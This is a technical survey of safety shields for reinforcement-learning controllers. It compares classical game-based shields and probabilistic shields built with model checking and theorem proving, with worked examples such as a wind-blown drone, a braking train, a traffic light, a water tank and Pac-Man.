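# Safety shields built on model checking and automated reasoning: what each approach trades between expressivity, precision, adaptivity and runtime cost

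## What a safety shield does and how shields are compared

A safety shield is a program that sits between a controller and the machine or simulation the controller operates. Before an action takes effect, the shield checks it against a mathematical model of the environment. If this check does not establish that the action is safe, the shield blocks or replaces it. The controller can be anything that picks actions, but most recent work concerns controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. Researchers first proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs, and applied them to learning systems a few years later.

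An agent that learns by trial and error in a physical system can cause collisions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem et al., 2025) sorts the remedies into three groups. An engineer can penalize unsafe actions in the reward, add a second cost function that the agent must keep low, or block unsafe actions outright, which is called shielding. The first two change what the agent learns to optimize but leave every action possible. The conference tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) adds that a limit on expected cost constrains the average over many runs and does not guarantee anything about a particular run. A shield applies to each action, both during and after training.

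### Controller, shield and environment

Without a shield, the controller picks an action, the environment responds, and the controller receives an observation of the new state and a reward. A shield can be added to this loop before or after the controller. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield receives the controller's chosen action, passes it on if it is safe according to the model, and otherwise substitutes a different one.

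The shield's position matters mostly for learning. Proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, two widely used learning algorithms, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, which makes a pre-shield simple to add. For algorithms without such a version, a post-shield is easier because it only overwrites the controller's unsafe actions. But *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that overwriting can slow exploration, and that it can also confuse the learning signal because the algorithm credits the reward to the action the controller chose instead of the one that earned it. Attaching the reward to the action the shield sent fixes the learning signal.

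A shield's position makes little difference to safety, because pre-shields and post-shields can be converted into each other. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives the conversion. A post-shield becomes a pre-shield when the designer lists exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. A pre-shield becomes a post-shield when the designer adds a rule for replacing any choice that is not on the list.

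The replacement is the fallback action, such as braking, landing, or taking the action with the lowest risk. A system also needs a fallback for when it ends up in a state with no safe action. If no safe action exists from the start, no shield can meet the requirement, and the designer has to relax it.

### Models, safety properties and proofs

A shield usually relies on a Markov decision process (MDP), a set of states and actions in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. The running example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is a delivery drone that flies between buildings on a windy day. A state is the grid cell the drone occupies, an action is a direction to steer in, and the wind makes the outcome uncertain. In one case, the drone is in cell 4A, with buildings in 5A and 5B, the next column to the east. If it steers north, it reaches 4B with probability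 p, but with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into 5B. If it steers east, it hits a building whichever way the wind blows. The MDP records these probabilities for every state and action. The temperature and the drone's destination don't affect collisions, so the designer leaves them out, which makes the shield's model much smaller than the environment in which the controller learns.

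The safety requirement must be equally exact. Designers often write it in linear temporal logic, which adds time operators to "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", X for "at the next step", F for "eventually" and U for "until". "The drone never collides" becomes G(¬collision). A rule that the drone must turn for home one step after any battery warning becomes G(warning → X turn_home).

Both are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Every violation of a safety property occurs within finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Logicians call the sequence of events up to that point a bad prefix. "The drone eventually delivers its parcel", written F(delivered), has no bad prefixes, because the parcel might still arrive no matter how much time has passed. That makes it a liveness property, which is harder for a shield to enforce because it is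 unclear when the shield should step in. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because "deliver within 30 minutes" fails at a definite moment.

Bad prefixes also make the computation manageable, because they turn a question about whole histories into one about reaching certain states. As Goodall and colleagues explain, every formula in the safety part of the logic translates into a small automaton that reads events one at a time and permanently enters a "violated" state once a bad prefix is complete. The battery rule needs three automaton states: nothing pending, turn due now, and violated. Pairing each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton gives a larger MDP, in this case at most three times the size, whose states record the relevant history. The probability that the drone obeys the rule is then one minus the probability of reaching a pair marked "violated".

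Model checking, a family of algorithms that decide whether a model satisfies a formally stated property, can be used to answer questions of that form. For an MDP, the algorithms also compute probabilities. To build a shield, the algorithm computes, for each state and action, the probability of a violation if all later actions are chosen to minimise it. It works backwards from the crash, starting by giving building cells probability 1. For each action in every other cell, it averages the values of the possible next cells, weighted by their probabilities, and the smallest average becomes the cell's value. Suppose the wind displaces the drone 5% of the time. In 4A, steering east then has risk 1. Steering north has risk 0.05 over one step. Over a longer horizon (the number of future steps over which the shield checks safety), its risk is 0.05 plus 0.95 times the lowest risk attainable from 4B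 in the remaining steps. With a limit of 0.1 and a horizon of one step, a shield allows north and blocks east. With a limit of 0.03 it blocks both, so the drone should never have entered 4A.

This procedure needs a finite list of states. A train's position and speed vary continuously, so no such list exists unless the designer chops both into intervals. A theorem prover avoids the list altogether. It derives a statement about all states at once from axioms, through logical steps that a computer checks. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that has to stop before a point e on the track. At each control cycle, at most T seconds apart, the train either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A. This is a hybrid system, one that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations.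 The theorem to prove has the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

which reads: if the initial condition holds, then however many times the controller acts and the physics runs its course, the train is still short of e.

The proof turns on a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and survives every cycle. For a train at position x with speed v, the invariant is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, meaning that the train could still stop in time if it braked now. Braking preserves this condition. Accelerating preserves it only if enough track remains to accelerate for a full cycle and then stop:

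x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

That inequality serves as the shield. At 20 metres per second, with B = 1, A = 0.5 and T = 1, the train needs 200 metres to stop, and the shield permits acceleration only if at least 230.4 metres remain. The same proof covers every positive value of A, B and T. However, somebody has to find the invariant and often has to guide the proof, whereas a model checker runs unattended once it has a model and a property.

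### Four measures and one condition

Expressivity is the range of environments and safety properties that an approach can describe. No single number measures it, but approaches can be compared by which features they support. A model may allow continuous states, accept ranges instead of exact probabilities, and include other agents or a controller that sees only part of the state. The property language may cover only "never enter these states", or it may also include rules with memory, like the one about the battery. The drone's MDP and the train's differential equations each cover cases that the other handles badly or not at all.

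Precision is how closely the shield's verdicts match the truth, and it is measured with two numbers. Permissiveness is the share of actually safe choices that the shield allows. True risk is the probability that the controller and shield together reach a bad state in the real environment, or in the most faithful simulation available. Both numbers are needed because a shield can easily score perfectly on one of them, either by keeping the drone on the ground, which removes all risk, or by allowing every choice, which makes it fully permissive. Permissiveness also depends on the controller. When a paper reports only how often its shield intervened, a cautious controller makes the shield look permissive, so a comparison between two shields needs to use the same controller for both.

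The true risk must be measured separately because the threshold in a shield's settings does not determine it. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, assesses each action by the danger from the current state onwards and ignores risks already taken. A controller can therefore take a series of individually acceptable risks, and Heck and colleagues point out that standard probabilistic shields do not keep the total risk below the stated limit.

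A shield that blocks too much can slow learning and lower the final reward, and a count of crashes measures neither. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind displaces a drone with 5% probability, and the shields look 20 steps ahead with risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds produced fewer crashes in training. With no shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way round the building and finished with a lower reward. The two shields that tolerated some risk let it pass between the buildings slightly farther from the walls, and with them it learned faster and got a higher reward than with no shield or the strictest one. This is one small grid, so it doesn't establish which thresholds work best in general.

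Adaptivity is the ability to change verdicts when new information about the environment arrives during operation. It can be judged by what kind of fact the shield can take into account, such as a new wind speed or an obstacle missing from the map, and by whether the guarantee still holds afterwards. A shield that only loosens its risk threshold as the controller improves is not adaptive in this sense, because its model of the environment stays the same. Adaptivity also has drawbacks. Learning algorithms that converge on an MDP still converge behind a shield, but the argument for this assumes that the shield's corrections stay fixed over time. An adaptive shield also needs new data, and collecting it can conflict with safety. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continuously revises its shield from the controller's own experience, so it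 has to consider exploration beyond the actions that the shield currently allows.

Runtime cost is the time and memory that the shield uses for each decision while the system operates. The most useful measure is seconds per decision, preferably for the slowest decision as well as the average, because a single late decision can let a drone hit a wall. Computation done beforehand is measured separately. An overnight calculation on a large server may be acceptable if the shield then answers in a microsecond on a cheap chip.

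These figures can be compared fairly only if the shields give the same guarantee, because a shield with a weaker guarantee can easily look faster and more permissive. An absolute guarantee covers everything the environment could do. Wind in 4A could blow the drone into 5B, so a shield with this guarantee keeps the drone out of 4A, however rare such gusts are. A probabilistic guarantee allows a stated level of risk. Guarantees also differ in how many steps they cover. Small risks accumulate over an unlimited horizon, and a risk of one in a thousand per step becomes a risk of about 63% over a thousand steps. Probabilistic shields therefore often look only a fixed number of steps ahead, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

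Every guarantee also depends on the model. Goodall and colleagues grade guarantees by what the designer knows about the system's dynamics. Exact knowledge supports hard or exactly quantified guarantees, a deliberately pessimistic model supports worst-case guarantees, and a model learned from data supports only statements with a confidence level or an empirical calibration. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the limit with a shield that can ensure the system never reaches a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the camera has recognised the obstacle.

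### Computing in advance or during operation

Feng and colleagues claim that existing shields built on model checking and automated reasoning work only by accepting "hard tradeoffs" between expressivity, safety, adaptivity, precision and runtime efficiency. They attribute these trade-offs to the aim of automating the whole calculation. They argue that methods that analyse reachable states during operation can adapt, but look only a limited distance ahead and need more time to be more precise. Methods that solve a finite model can look ahead without limit, they say, but have to divide continuous motion into discrete steps and scale badly as the number of dimensions grows. This description is fair but incomplete, and it comes from proponents of a rival method, in which an expert proves safety in advance for a formula whose parameters the shield fills in during operation. Their main table of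 rewards and crashes compares that method with no shield and with a non-adaptive version of itself, but not with the model-checking shields they criticise. This leaves open whether the trade-offs are inherent in shielding or come from particular ways of computing a shield.

One of them concerns when the computation happens. A shield computed in advance, or offline, is in effect a table with a verdict for every state and action. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells with four directions, the drone's table has 40,000 entries, and reading one takes almost no time. Adding a second drone makes every pair of positions a separate state, so there are 100 million states and 400 million entries. A third drone brings the number of states to a trillion. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes this growth as exponential and gives it as the reason offline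 shields suit only small environments. Leaving out details that don't affect safety reduces the number of states. By 2020, researchers had built shields for environments with billions of states, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, though real applications may need far more. The table also assumes that the environment stays the same. If a crane goes up on the route, every entry calculated from the cells it occupies may be wrong, and the designer has to compute the table again.

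An online shield, which computes during operation, analyses only the states reachable within a few steps. In five steps the drone can reach at most 121 cells, and two drones together fewer than 15,000 pairs of positions, against 100 million in the full table. Since the shield rebuilds this small model each time, it can include the crane as soon as somebody reports it. But the calculation must finish before the drone's next decision, and each step added to the horizon makes it larger. Könighofer and colleagues run the calculation between decisions, so while a service robot rolls down a corridor, the shield computes which turns at the far end are safe. They give no upper bound on how long this takes, so the robot must be able to wait. With a short horizon, the robot may also reach a position that looked safe over the next k steps but from which every action is risky.

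A designer can imitate adaptivity offline by preparing a separate table for every model that might be true. Ten possible wind speeds require ten tables, and adding ten possible payloads raises that to a hundred.

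## 2015–2018: Shields computed from two-player games

The first shields were computed entirely in advance and were meant for digital hardware instead of learning systems. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) aimed to protect designs that were too complex for a model checker to verify, or that contained another company's components without their source code. Reactive synthesis, an existing alternative, generates a correct controller directly from its specification, but that specification must be complete, and writing it can be as hard as building the controller by hand. A shield requires a specification of only the few properties that must never fail. The algorithm that builds the shield does not use the controller's internal design, so the controller's size does not affect the computation needed to build the shield, and the same shield works for any controller with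 the same inputs and outputs.

### Correcting a controller and handing back control

Their main example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller receives a signal when an emergency vehicle approaches, and it sets the lights for both roads. The shield has to enforce three rules:

1. The two lights are never green at the same time.
2. Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
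3. Green never passes from one road to the other without a moment when both lights are red.

The rules about simultaneous green lights and emergency vehicles concern a single moment, so a fixed table of corrections, built from three logic gates, can enforce them. The rule about passing through red depends on the previous output, so the shield also needs memory. The synthesis tool took a fraction of a second to produce a shield for all three rules, with 41 gates and five one-bit memory cells.

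The controller may do useful things that the safety rules don't mention, such as reducing queues. A shield should therefore leave correct outputs alone and return control soon after an error. This makes the choice of correction important, because nobody knows what the controller will do next. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) compares two shields for a junction without the emergency signal. At step 2 the controller wrongly turns both lights green.

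| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | both red | both green | first green | first green | both red |
| Shield A | both red | second green | both red | first green | both red |
| Shield B | both red | both red | first green | first green | both red |

Both shields obey the rules, but shield A gives green to the second road, so at step 3 it has to overwrite an output that would otherwise have been fine. Shield B returns control after one step.

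Bloem and colleagues limit these follow-on corrections with a number k. After an error, a "k-stabilizing" shield may depart from the controller's outputs for at most k consecutive steps, including the step of the error. Since any correct output could have been the intended one, the algorithm tracks all the states that those outputs would have led to and drops the ones that later outputs rule out. It counts a second error only when an output fits none of the remaining states. If a second error occurs during the recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its departures from the controller's outputs. The tool starts with k = 1 and raises k until it finds a shield.

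For some rules, no value of k works. Suppose a controller must choose one of two behaviours at the start and keep to it forever, but its first output fits neither. The shield must pick one, and if the controller then follows the other, the shield has to overwrite its outputs indefinitely because of that single error. Könighofer and colleagues introduced "admissible" shields for such cases in 2017. These guarantee the shortest possible recovery when recovery can be guaranteed. Otherwise, they pick the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the controller's later outputs happen to help.

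The time needed to track every combination of possible states grows exponentially with the number of states in the safety automaton, which detects violations. Bloem and colleagues measured this on rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. An automaton with 3 states took 0.1 seconds, one with 15 states took 65 seconds, and one with 18 states took 242 seconds. Three of the nine rule sets produced no result within an hour. The number of signals also matters. Of two rule sets with 12 states each, the one with three output signals took 0.1 seconds, while the one with seven did not finish within an hour. Bloem and colleagues did not consider this a practical problem, because they expected the critical properties of a real system to be few and simple.

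### Adding a model of the environment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; AAAI conference, 2018) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. The traffic light shield needs no information about roads or cars, because its rules concern only the controller's inputs and outputs. A learning agent's hazards, however, usually depend on how its surroundings behave. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge, so the shield needs a model of how the car moves to determine when braking must start.

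The environment model, called an abstraction, is a finite automaton that accepts every sequence of actions and observations the real environment can produce. Because it may also accept sequences that never occur, and contains no probabilities, the real environment can have infinitely many states and unknown transition probabilities.

The running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per second, and households draw off between 0 and 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner tries to save energy and has to discover how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The abstraction describes how the level can change, and the safety automaton records how recently the valve was switched. Pairing their states gives a game with 602 states.

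In this game, one player, the environment, chooses what happens to the water level within the stated limits, and the other, the system, opens or closes the valve. The system wins if no rule is ever broken, which makes this a safety game. Treating households as an opponent ensures that the shield works for every pattern of use, even though real households aren't trying to empty the tank.

The game must also include events that the abstraction excludes, such as a pipe delivering 3 litres per second. Alshiekh and colleagues count these as wins for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that match its abstraction. If such an event happens in operation, the abstraction is wrong, and the shield allows every action from then on. Some later shields repair the violated assumption instead.

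### Solving the game

The shield needs the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid a violation forever. The algorithm finds it by elimination:

W₀ = all states that are not bad

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ with at least one action whose every possible outcome is in Wᵢ

The computation stops when a round removes no states. The set that remains is called a fixed point. Every earlier round removes at least one state, so the computation always stops if the game is finite.

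In a simple example, a corridor has cells A, B and C in a row, followed by a pit. A robot can move left or right, and moving left in A leaves it in A. The floor in C is slippery, so every action there may lead to the pit.

The algorithm starts with A, B and C. In round one, it keeps A and B, because moving left from either leads to A, and removes C, because none of C's actions is certain to avoid the pit. In round two, moving left from A or B still leads to A, so nothing changes and the winning region is {A, B}.

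The shield then allows an action if all its possible outcomes are in the winning region. In A it allows both directions. In B it blocks "move right", even though C is not itself harmful and the robot might get out again by luck.

The same calculation produces the limits for the water tank, so the designer doesn't have to work them out. Once the valve opens, water must flow in for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nobody uses any water, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. Closing the valve can lower the level by 3 litres over the next three seconds, so when the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

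*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same computation from the opposite direction. The algorithm marks the bad states, then works backwards, marking every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state. This takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. On the article's drone grid, the marking spreads from the buildings to the cells from which the wind can force a crash in one step, then two, then three.

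### Why the shield is safe and maximally permissive

A shielded system is provably safe if it starts in the winning region and the environment behaves as the abstraction permits. Every allowed action keeps the system in that region, which contains no bad states. Every state in the region also has at least one allowed action, so the shield never has to block them all. The proof holds for any controller, whether fully trained, untrained or choosing at random.

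The shield also blocks as little as possible. The algorithm removes a state in round one only if the environment can respond to every system action in a way that leads to a bad state. It removes a state in round two only if the environment can always force the system into a bad state or one removed in round one. Later rounds work the same way, so the environment can force a violation from every removed state. The shield blocks only actions that could lead to one of those states.

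Alshiekh and colleagues prove that any shield offering the same guarantee from the same abstraction must block every action that theirs blocks. For each blocked action, they construct an MDP that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and that gives a positive probability to every outcome the abstraction allows. In this MDP, taking the action creates some chance of a violation no matter what the learner does afterwards. Since the abstraction does not rule out that this MDP is the real environment, a shield that allowed the action could not offer the guarantee. Researchers proved in 2026 that this result does not carry over to probabilistic safety.

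The weakness of this rule is that "some chance" covers a one-in-a-billion event as well as a certain one. Suppose the floor in B is also slightly slippery, so that once in a million attempts a robot moving left slides to the right, into C. No action in B is then certain to stay safe, so B drops out in round two. If a robot in A can slip into B in the same way, A drops out in round three and the winning region is empty. No shield exists, even though a robot that keeps moving left in A has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of slipping on both of its next two moves and reaching C. Later shields avoid this by setting a threshold on the probability of harm.

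### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in five environments on a desktop computer.

| Environment | Safety rules | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 9 × 9 cells | no crashes into walls; at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 seconds |
| Grid of 15 × 9 cells | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Car driving around a block | no crashes into walls | 2 seconds |
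| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | surface before oxygen runs out; don't surface without divers while oxygen is sufficient | not reported |
| Water tank | no overflow or running dry; three seconds between valve changes | under 1 second |

In the grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. It used tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each action in each state. The experiments varied whether the robot proposed one action or a ranked list of three, from which the post-shield took the first safe one. They also varied whether the robot was penalised for proposals that the shield rejected.

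Only the robots without a shield received negative rewards. On the smaller grid, the shielded robot reached the highest reward, but a robot with no shield and large penalties for unsafe actions never did. On the larger grid, only the robot with a shield, a ranked list of three actions and no penalties for rejected proposals found the optimal path.

The shielded robots also tended to learn faster, but blocking unsafe actions may not be the only reason. When the shield rejected a proposal, the robot updated its estimates for both the rejected action and the one it carried out. If it proposed a list of three actions, it could update up to four estimates in one step. The grid experiments don't separate the benefit of these extra updates from the benefit of avoiding crashes. The grid abstractions were exact, so these tests provide little evidence of how a shield performs with a rough model.

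The car experiment used a rougher abstraction. The learner was a deep Q-network, which used a neural network to estimate the values of actions from the car's position and heading. The shield's only input was which side of the car was less than 60 pixels from a wall. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. With the shield, the car never crashed and learned faster than without it, when it was still crashing at the end of training.

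In *Seaquest* the shield did not change the learner's performance, and the shielded submarine never broke the two rules. The learner's only input was the screen, whereas the shield got the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable sensors for these. In the water tank, two learning algorithms found an optimal policy both with and without the shield, but considerably sooner with it.

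These results are mostly reward curves and do not include how long each decision took. A newer experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* supports the finding about learning speed. It used proximal policy optimization on another small grid, with two drones. In the shield's model, the second drone was actively trying to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded drone never violated the safety rule and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone took. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward.

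The shield has to stay on after training. If the learner receives a penalty for each rejected action, it tends to avoid those actions, but its final policy may still choose some of them. If it receives the normal reward instead, it has no reason to avoid them, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones.

### Performance on the four measures

These shields can enforce any property in the safety part of linear temporal logic, including rules that depend on past events. They can handle other agents without assuming anything about those agents' goals. They can't express a rule such as "the risk of a crash stays below 1%", because the model has no probabilities. They can't enforce liveness properties either, unless the designer adds a deadline.

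Deadlines can make a shield slow to compute and large. In the 2015 experiments, a shield enforcing that an event happens within 256 steps took 33 seconds to compute. For a more complicated pattern, extending the deadline from 12 to 16 steps raised the shield's computation time from 5.4 to 377 seconds and its size from 2,901 to 13,140 gates.

The established techniques also work only with true-or-false signals, not the real-valued signals found throughout physical systems, as Wu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Shield Synthesis for Real*. This is why the car's shield needed its 60-pixel limit.

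The shield adds very little runtime overhead because it only looks up its verdicts. The hardware version corrects an output within the same time step. If the rules depend on past events, the argument that learning still converges requires the learner to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's.

This approach takes time to compute the shield in advance and memory to store it. The game can have as many states as the number of abstraction states multiplied by the number of automaton states, and both numbers can grow quickly. Each extra water tank or drone multiplies the number of abstraction states, and recording the water level to a tenth of a litre instead of a whole litre multiplies it by roughly ten for each tank. Combining rules can also multiply the number of automaton states, so ten rules with three states each can increase the total by a factor of 59,049. The algorithm's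 running time is linear in the size of the game graph, but the graph can grow exponentially with the number of tanks, drones and rules.

Könighofer (2023), in *Formal Methods for Trusted AI*, lists huge shield databases among the main challenges. The *Seaquest* shield kept its model small by including only depth, oxygen and divers. Compression also helps, and Bloem and colleagues stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which can represent many states without listing each one. Three of their bus arbiter tests still timed out.

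The classical shield does not adapt when the system changes. If a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, the tank's shield still allows the valve to open at a level of 93, and the tank may overflow three seconds later. Computing a new shield takes less than a second for the tank but could take far too long for a large system.

The shield's precision depends on whether its verdicts are compared with the abstraction or with the real environment. Relative to the abstraction, they are exact, because the shield passes no unsafe action and blocks no safe one. In the real environment, the risk is zero as long as the abstraction covers everything that happens, but the shield may block many harmless actions. One cause is a coarse abstraction. A single observation doesn't show whether a wall is 59 pixels away or 1, so the car's shield has to apply the same restrictions in both cases. Finer categories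 would let it allow more actions but would require a larger table. The other cause is that the shield doesn't account for how likely each outcome is, which a more detailed abstraction can't correct.

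## 2018–2020: Shields based on the probability of harm

Many real systems have no action that is absolutely safe, because sensors and motors occasionally fail. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a model that leaves out such failures is too optimistic, while one that always assumes them is too pessimistic to be useful. Similarly, a drone can't rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies erratically. A designer who knows roughly how likely these events are can accept a small risk instead of requiring absolute safety.

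Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues developed this idea for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020), first circulated in 2018. They note that Bouton and colleagues independently developed a similar approach for automated driving. In their setting, one shielded agent shares a map with several other moving agents. Their main test is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a learning program steers Pac-Man through a maze to collect dots while ghosts try to catch him. In a second test, the program drives a forklift around a warehouse among other forklifts.

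### Leaving the rewards out of the model

A complete model of Pac-Man records each character's position, whose turn it is to move, and which dots remain. The dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches Pac-Man in the next few moves, so Jansen and colleagues build a separate "safety-relevant" MDP without them. In a maze with 60 open cells and one ghost, this MDP has 60 × 60 × 2 = 7,200 states. If every cell can hold a dot, the complete model has 2⁶⁰ times as many, because each dot is either present or gone.

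Jansen and colleagues report that their safety-relevant models were at least ten billion times smaller than the full ones. For a classic Pac-Man maze, the safety-relevant model had about 10¹² states, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the full model. Only the shield uses the smaller model, while the learning program still plays the full game, including the dots.

The designer needs a map, a list of unsafe situations and a description of how every other agent behaves to build this model. Pac-Man's own moves always succeed in the model, so all the uncertainty comes from the ghosts. A model of a drone in the wind would also need probabilities for the drone's own movements.

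Jansen and colleagues learned the ghosts' behaviour by watching them in small mazes. They divided each maze into zones relative to the ghost, such as "near" or "to the north", and counted which way the ghost went when Pac-Man was in each zone. Suppose that, with Pac-Man nearby to the north, a ghost at a junction went north 80 times, west 15 times, east 5 times and south never. The model then gives these directions probabilities of 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 and 0. Because the zones are relative, the designer can reuse the results in a larger maze.

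This method assumes that a ghost reacts the same way wherever in a zone Pac-Man is. It also treats a move that nobody observed as impossible, so the shield offers no protection against it. Jansen and colleagues mention an alternative formula, softmax, which would give every move at least a small probability. To estimate how much data is needed, they cite Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. By this inequality, 738 observations are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A ghost's behaviour involves many such probabilities, one for each combination of position, zone and direction.

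### Computing the lowest achievable risk

The model checker uses value iteration to compute the lowest achievable risk of each action. Value iteration repeats the backward calculation from the drone example once for each step of the horizon.

The slippery corridor, for which the two-player game produced no shield, shows what the probabilities add. A robot that moves left in cell A or B slips one cell to the right once in a million attempts. Suppose that moving left in C drops the robot into the pit half the time and otherwise takes it to B, and that no other action in C is safer. The lowest achievable risks are then:

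| Steps ahead | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 in 2 million | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 2 million | slightly over 0.5 |

A shield that uses probabilities can distinguish A and B, which are almost perfectly safe, from C, which is not. Over three steps in B, the risk is 1 in 2 million for moving left and 1 in 2 for moving right.

With an unlimited horizon, the risk would be 1 from every cell, so the shield could not distinguish good actions from bad ones. Jansen and colleagues found the same in many of their examples. They also point out that errors in a learned model accumulate over longer horizons. They used a horizon of ten steps in their experiments.

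The calculation optimistically assumes that the controller will act as safely as possible after the current action. Jansen and colleagues considered the opposite assumption, that it will always take the worst action available. A limit on the risk calculated this way would hold whatever the controller did next, but it could rule out every action. In the corridor, the robot can walk from A into the pit in three moves, so over four steps even moving left in A would count as dangerous.

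Under the optimistic assumption, the shield never blocks the safest action, so the controller always has an action available. The shield also leaves the lowest achievable risk in each state unchanged, but the rule does not limit the total risk of a run.

### Turning risks into verdicts

The shield stores the computed risks in a table and compares them when the controller needs to act. Jansen and colleagues use a relative rule with a parameter δ between 0 and 1. An action a is allowed in state s if

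δ × risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk available in s

With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0, every action passes. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows an action if half its risk is no more than the lowest risk, so an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. If three actions have risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2, the limit is 0.04, and the shield allows the first two and blocks the third.

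If the safest action has zero risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, for any δ above zero. It blocks an action with a risk of one in a billion just as it blocks one with a risk of 0.2, so over the chosen horizon it is as strict as a classical shield. The effect is similar when the safest action has a very small risk. In cell A of the corridor, with three steps to go, moving right has a risk of only 1 in 2 million, but the shield blocks it because moving left is a million times safer.

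The rule becomes lenient when every option is dangerous. With δ = 0.5 and a lowest risk of 0.5, even an action certain to cause harm would pass. To prevent this, a designer has to raise δ in such states, which Jansen and colleagues allow. Heck and colleagues describe δ as hard to tune.

An additive rule allows any action whose risk exceeds the lowest by no more than a fixed margin. The introduction to the 2018 paper describes the shield this way, although the formal definition is multiplicative. With a margin of 0.02, the additive rule gives the same results as the multiplicative rule for the three actions above, but the two rules differ in very safe and very dangerous states.

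*TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) applies a relative rule to the probability of staying safe instead of the probability of harm. An action passes if its probability of staying safe is at least λ times that of the safest available action. This removes the problem at zero risk, since with λ = 0.9 and a perfectly safe alternative, actions with a risk of up to 0.1 still pass. The tool also offers a fixed limit for all states.

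The following table gives the highest risk that each rule accepts, depending on the safest action available:

| Lowest risk in the state | Relative to risk, δ = 0.5 | Additive, margin 0.02 | Relative to safety, λ = 0.9 | Fixed limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.118 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.19 | no action passes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | no action passes |

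Jansen and colleagues rejected fixed limits because some states offer only risky actions. More recent shields often combine two rules. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* both use a fixed limit but switch to an additive margin in states where no action meets the limit.

Because the table stores risks rather than verdicts, the designer can change δ during operation without recomputing anything. Jansen and colleagues used this to relax the shield when the learner stopped making progress and to tighten it once progress resumed. They therefore call the shield "adaptive", but its model of the ghosts stays the same.

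### Splitting up a trillion states

Even without the dots, a model with 10¹² states is too large to solve in one piece. Storing one eight-byte number per state would take 8 terabytes. Jansen and colleagues used a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so they split the problem into smaller parts.

The risks in one state don't depend on what the shield blocks elsewhere, because the safest actions always remain available. The model checker can therefore analyze states separately and in parallel. For each state, it needs to examine only the next ten steps, so it can ignore ghosts too far away to reach Pac-Man in that time. The designer can also limit the shield to a few critical places, such as the crossings near the warehouse exit.

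Jansen and colleagues also calculated the risk from each ghost separately, so each extra ghost adds to the computation instead of multiplying it. They combined the results as if the captures were independent. If one ghost catches Pac-Man with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.2, the combined risk is 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.28.

This shortcut can underestimate the danger. Suppose two ghosts approach Pac-Man from opposite ends of a corridor. The calculation for the left ghost assumes that Pac-Man will run right, and the calculation for the right ghost assumes that he will run left. Each may give a risk of zero, even though he can't run both ways and is trapped.

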